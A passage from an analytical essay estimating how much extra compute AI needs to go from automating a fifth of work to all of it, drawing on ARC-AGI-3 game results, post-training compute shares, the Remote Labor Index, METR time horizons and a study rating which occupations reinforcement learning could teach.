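| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

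In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software condenses the older parts of a long session. GPT-5.6 Sol's low official score on ARC-AGI-3 had puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for decades. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that with both features turned on, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the standard setup.

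Memory made a larger difference than extended reasoning. With extended reasoning turned off, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2 percent in the standard setup and 96.7 percent in the adapted one. This fits Patel's complaint that written notes are a poor substitute for what a learner retains. But the model retained what it needed, at least for the length of a game, without any change to its parameters, so this kind of learning doesn't require a new algorithm.

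In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning level used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could solve the games. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post from November 2025, had argued that machines learn thousands of times more slowly than people. Its main example was AlphaStar, which played *StarCraft II* against itself for 60,000 years of game time, over 2,500 times as long as a generous estimate of a professional's practice. GPT-6 Astra's result is the better comparison for occupational training, because the model could draw on its general training in each new game, much as an adult starting a job draws on years of earlier learning. AlphaStar had learned only from *StarCraft II*, first by imitating a large set of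 recorded human games and then by playing itself.

Running the model on the 55 games used for official testing cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 a game, compared with about $13 a game for the human volunteers. This difference suggests that the model made up for having little experience by doing a lot of computation, although prices are a poor guide to compute. The compute used to run a trained system also isn't part of the effective FLOP gap.

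At METR's assumed growth rate, effective compute rises about 5.5-fold, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, in eight months. If that rate held between March and November, AI went from failing almost completely at these games to beating the typical person while effective compute grew by much less than Davidson's 4 orders of magnitude. That would support a narrow gap, but compute wasn't the only thing that changed.

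Some of the improvement came from people working out how to use the models. Zeng and colleagues built software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against earlier moves and then use it to plan. Using this software, Anthropic's models scored 99 percent on the 25 public games in July. However, Zeng and colleagues gave a stronger model a second try at games where the first had scored below 80, and kept the better result. The models evidently already had much of the necessary ability. By September, without this software, GPT-6 Astra was inventing its own compact notation for a game's rules.

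Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The foundation thinks something like this happened with its two earlier tests, which used coloured grids without any interaction. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful attempts. This makes the model better at that kind of puzzle, but not necessarily better at learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly argues that tests like these may measure skill at one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

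The foundation's public competition gives this criticism some support. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent, and that all the winning programs can run offline. The contest used a different set of private games, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the others. Still, a small team's program, which nobody would expect to learn accountancy, did well on unfamiliar games without access to a leading company's model.

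### What the games leave out

Learning one of these games is somewhat like starting a job. Both require a person to find out how things work by trying them, decide what to aim for and apply early lessons to harder situations, though a new employee usually gets more help.

But most of the games take people only a few minutes, and the designers aimed for a limit of about twenty minutes. The rules never change, the same move in the same situation always has the same result, and it is obvious when a level is complete. By contrast, a trainee electrician may not find out about a bad connection for years, and a new manager may never find out which decision made a colleague resign. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

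Games also don't test whether a system can work out what another person wants. A game's goal is hidden but fixed, whereas the goal at work often depends on what someone else has in mind. Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra solved extremely hard problems but had great trouble working out what the user wanted. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was impressed by the September results, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he still predicted many problems with open-ended real tasks. Although this evidence is only a user's impression and a critic's forecast, it concerns abilities that nearly every occupation requires.

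The games are also weak evidence about improvement over weeks or months, because each one starts afresh. A system that forgot everything overnight could still score 100 percent. Patel's editors became valuable because they remembered last month's mistakes. To test that ability, researchers could put an AI in one workplace for six months, without its developers retraining it, and compare its errors at the start and end.

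ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that a trained model can learn a small, self-contained system of rules from very little experience. This supports the view that a general learner needs little extra compute to learn more kinds of work, and it counts against the view that current methods can't learn quickly at all. The evidence is much weaker for learning a whole occupation, because the games leave out the slow part of learning one.

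### How much compute later training takes

After a model's general training on text, developers use more compute to make it useful, by training it on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning. The amount of compute they use in this second stage gives some idea of how much it takes to add new skills after general training.

Training a language model to follow instructions once took little compute compared with the model's original training. In 2022, OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions and a direct forerunner of ChatGPT. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 1e15 FLOP per second for a day. Further training on examples took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, which together added only 1.8 percent. Yet people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the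 original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. InstructGPT also followed some instructions in languages and programming tasks that had hardly appeared in the later training.

The share has grown a lot since then. DeepSeek reported about 147,000 hours of chip time for training its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, around 5 percent of the 2.8 million hours used for the general model it was built on. By the end of that year, it put the later training of DeepSeek-V3.2 at more than 10 percent of the cost of general training. In July 2025, xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 on the same scale as general training. These figures come from different companies and mix FLOP, chip time and cost, so they are better evidence that the share is growing than of how fast.

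A rising share matters for the compute gap only if the extra compute buys skills one at a time. Suppose that a system has reached the 20 percent mark by learning 200 of 1,000 equally valuable occupations, and that its later training took a fraction s of the compute for its general training. If that later training bought each occupation separately, learning all 1,000 takes five times as much of it:

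gap = (1 + 5s) / (1 + s)

None of the models in the table had reached the 20 percent mark, but their shares show how the result depends on s.

| Model | Later training as a share of general training | Gap if it buys separate skills |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 1.8% | 1.07 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 5% | 1.2 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10% or more | 1.4 times or more |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | 3 times |

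Covering the other 800 occupations would add only 7 percent to the total compute at InstructGPT's share, but would triple it at Grok 4's. The total still can't grow more than fivefold, because this is the equal-compute calculation in another form.

If the later training instead teaches the model to reason, check its work and recover from mistakes, the model can use those abilities in the other 800 occupations as well. A large s would then be part of the compute needed to build the general learner. The gap could stay narrow even if reinforcement learning took more compute than general training.

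There is evidence for both possibilities. Some skills carried over between fields in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and general models have become good at parts of protein design. But *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know a lot about it and can get exact feedback on their answers. It says they still depend on task-specific training, though they now train on chains of reasoning for each task. Models scored under 1 percent on the paper's games when it was written, and GPT-6 Astra's later success on them weakens the claim. However, the games give exact feedback, so results on them don't show how well models would do in fields without it.

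The November 2025 post cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord which suggests that training separate skills would take a great deal of electricity. Scaling up reinforcement learning again by as much as developers had already scaled it would take five times the electricity that the world generates in a year. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects to reach full automation just by enlarging that stage of training. The calculation is less informative about effective compute, which also grows when better algorithms get more from the same electricity. The post also said that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field, but eight months later GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture.

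The growing share of compute spent on later training counts somewhat against the view that breadth takes little extra compute, because one can no longer argue that later training uses almost none. Deciding between the views would require a better measurement. A developer could provide one by training a model in 50 occupations and recording how much extra compute the 51st took.

### Whole freelance projects

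*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how much paid work AI can do from start to finish. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly through the freelance site Upwork. The projects include architectural drawings, animation, product design, data analysis and video games. Half took a person more than 11.5 hours, and the average was about 29 hours. The typical price was $200.

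An AI agent gets the client's brief and the same files the freelancer had. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In the first results, published in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5 percent.

At the time, this result contrasted sharply with those of other tests. Mazeika and colleagues cite research in which AI came close to professionals on shorter tasks such as writing and searching the web. Earlier benchmarks had concentrated on software, research and writing, where models were already strong, while the *Remote Labor Index* includes a lot of design, audio and video. The difference is some evidence that AI needs extra compute to learn each field.

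But part of the difference may come from the length of the projects. Suppose a project has ten parts and the client will reject it if any part is bad. A system that gets each part right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, will complete fewer than 3 percent of projects. At 95 percent, it will complete about 60 percent. A moderate improvement in reliability could therefore cause a sudden rise in automation in many fields at once, much as in Davidson's toy case of jobs that share most of their basic tasks. Mazeika and colleagues also compared the agents with each other and found steady improvement that the automation rate was too low to show.

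The 2.5 percent score from October 2025 is too old to show what AI can do at the end of 2026. Several generations of models have come out since, and the top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 2.5 percent to 100 percent within eight months. Any later score on the index would also reflect only the kinds of work it includes. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes physical work, projects that involve talking to the client, and work whose results take time to appear. It also leaves out some back-end programming that AI might do well. A system could complete every project in the index without having learned how a particular client likes to work.

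The first results are only weak evidence of a wide gap between fields. AI fell below the standard on nearly every kind of project, and low scores everywhere don't show how far apart the fields are. Measuring the gap would require knowing which kinds of project AI passes first and how much extra compute the last ones take.

### Task lengths in different fields

In July 2025, METR compared fields more directly by estimating time horizons for several kinds of work. A time horizon here is the length of task that a model completes about half the time. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, mathematics and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. Their horizons for using a computer through its screen, as an office worker does, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly,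 at about 0.6 doublings a year.

These ratios give a rough estimate of the compute gap between the fields. If horizons double every four months, a field that is 40 to 100 times behind needs about 21 to 27 months to catch up. At METR's assumed growth rate, effective compute increases by about 2 to 2.4 orders of magnitude in that time. This is well above the factor of five in the equal-cost calculation but much less than Davidson's 4 orders of magnitude.

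The estimate assumes that progress comes from effective compute at a steady rate, which may not have been true of screen work. Models had trained on huge amounts of code and mathematics but very few recordings of people using office software, so much of the delay may have come from missing data. AI companies have since paid for large numbers of simulated workplaces to supply that data. Driving is also hard to compare, because the software has to run on a car's computer and be far more reliable than a system that only has to pass half the time.

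METR's comparison is moderately good evidence that different fields need different amounts of compute. It covers obviously different kinds of work and found large differences in AI ability between them. But the similar growth rates in desk work suggest that something shared was improving all of it, as a common base would. If each field depended mainly on its own training, the rates would probably have differed more.

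### Which jobs reinforcement learning could teach

Time horizons have been measured for only a few fields. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) tried to cover the whole American economy. They asked how feasible it would be to train a model by reinforcement learning on each of 17,951 tasks from 894 occupations in the O*NET database.

They had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rate the tasks. It first decided whether a task needed a physical body, and any task that did scored zero. The others got marks from 1 to 10 on eight features:

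- how reliably someone can check the result
- how cheaply software can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information the system can see
- how little the task varies from one case to the next
- how short the chain of decisions is
- how quickly and precisely feedback arrives
- how easily software can operate the necessary tools
- how concrete the finished product is

The average mark S then becomes a score out of 100:

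task score = (S − 1) / 9 × 100

An average mark of 7, for example, gives a score of 67. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, with more weight on the important ones. Data entry clerks scored highest, at 76, followed by proofreaders, payroll clerks and order clerks. Forty-seven occupations scored zero, including dishwashers and stonemasons.

| Group of occupations | Average score |
|---|---|
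| Computing and mathematics | 56.1 |
| Office and administrative support | 53.2 |
| Business and finance | 50.4 |
| Installation and maintenance | 11.7 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 11.0 |
| Construction | 7.6 |

Some results differ from earlier rankings based on what language models can already help with. Power plant operators and railway conductors move up, because their work has clear outcomes that software can simulate. Chief executives move down, which agrees with Ngo's argument that developers can't easily create the training data for running a company. Executives score lowest of any seniority level, and mid-level workers score highest.

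The ranking overstates the unevenness in AI ability that matters for the compute gap. About 44 percent of tasks scored zero because they need a body, but Davidson's definition includes the thinking behind physical work. The average for all occupations was 29, so the tasks that don't need a body must have averaged about 52, close to the figure for office work.

Nobody trained a model on any of these tasks for the study. Two other language models produced very similar rankings, with correlations of about 0.97, but all three learned from much the same human writing and could make the same mistakes. The scores aren't measured in FLOP, so a task with a score of 76 doesn't necessarily take half as much compute as one with 38.

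The method also assumes that developers build a training environment for each task. Tomei and Klein Teeselink have shown where this is likely to be easy and where it isn't, and if developers do build the environments, the differences are large enough to make a wide gap plausible. A general learner wouldn't need these environments, just as a new chief executive doesn't need a simulated company. The study therefore describes what might happen if AI needs separate training for each field, but it gives very little evidence about whether AI does need it.

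### Whether replacement could be sudden

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that any single advance will matter as much as the argument from human learning implies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, he argued that no milestone companies reach in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work (Narayanan, 2026). His argument rests on AI as Normal Technology, a framework he developed with Sayash Kapoor. It treats inventing a technology, developing useful products from it and getting people to adopt them as separate stages that each take time. They usually compare AI to electricity. Factories got most of the benefit of electric motors only after decades, when owners had rearranged buildings and work around them.

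Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. He makes an exception for a future break with past trends, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, though he says this possibility doesn't worry him much.

His argument mostly concerns what happens after AI becomes capable. Employers could take twenty years to reorganise even if the effective FLOP gap is very narrow. But capability and adoption overlap under Davidson's definition, which allows organisations only a year to put AI to work on a task. If building a usable product takes five years for each occupation, AI can't "readily" perform that work at the start of the five years, even if a model has all the necessary skills.

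A general learner would shorten this stage. People had to redesign factories around electric motors because the motors couldn't adapt to the way a factory already worked. An AI that asked questions and remembered the answers could fit into a company's existing arrangements, as a new employee does. Obtaining licences, settling legal responsibility and earning customers' trust would still take time. Narayanan's reasoning is therefore persuasive about AI that needs a separate product for each job, but less so about AI that can learn any job as people do.

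Mazeika and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite of his conclusion, that a system able to automate all of today's remote work could probably learn new jobs too. This is plausible, because freelance clients constantly make requests that are new in some way, and it would be hard to train a system for all of them in advance. If they are right, displaced office workers couldn't count on moving into newly invented remote jobs, since the same system would soon learn those as well.

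Their suggestion is about a system that can already do all remote work, which is the far end of the gap. It leaves open whether AI that can do a fifth of that work has the same ability to learn unfamiliar work, and the width of the gap depends on that. Developers could also get surprisingly far with a large collection of separately trained skills, which would cover familiar kinds of project but fail on a new one.
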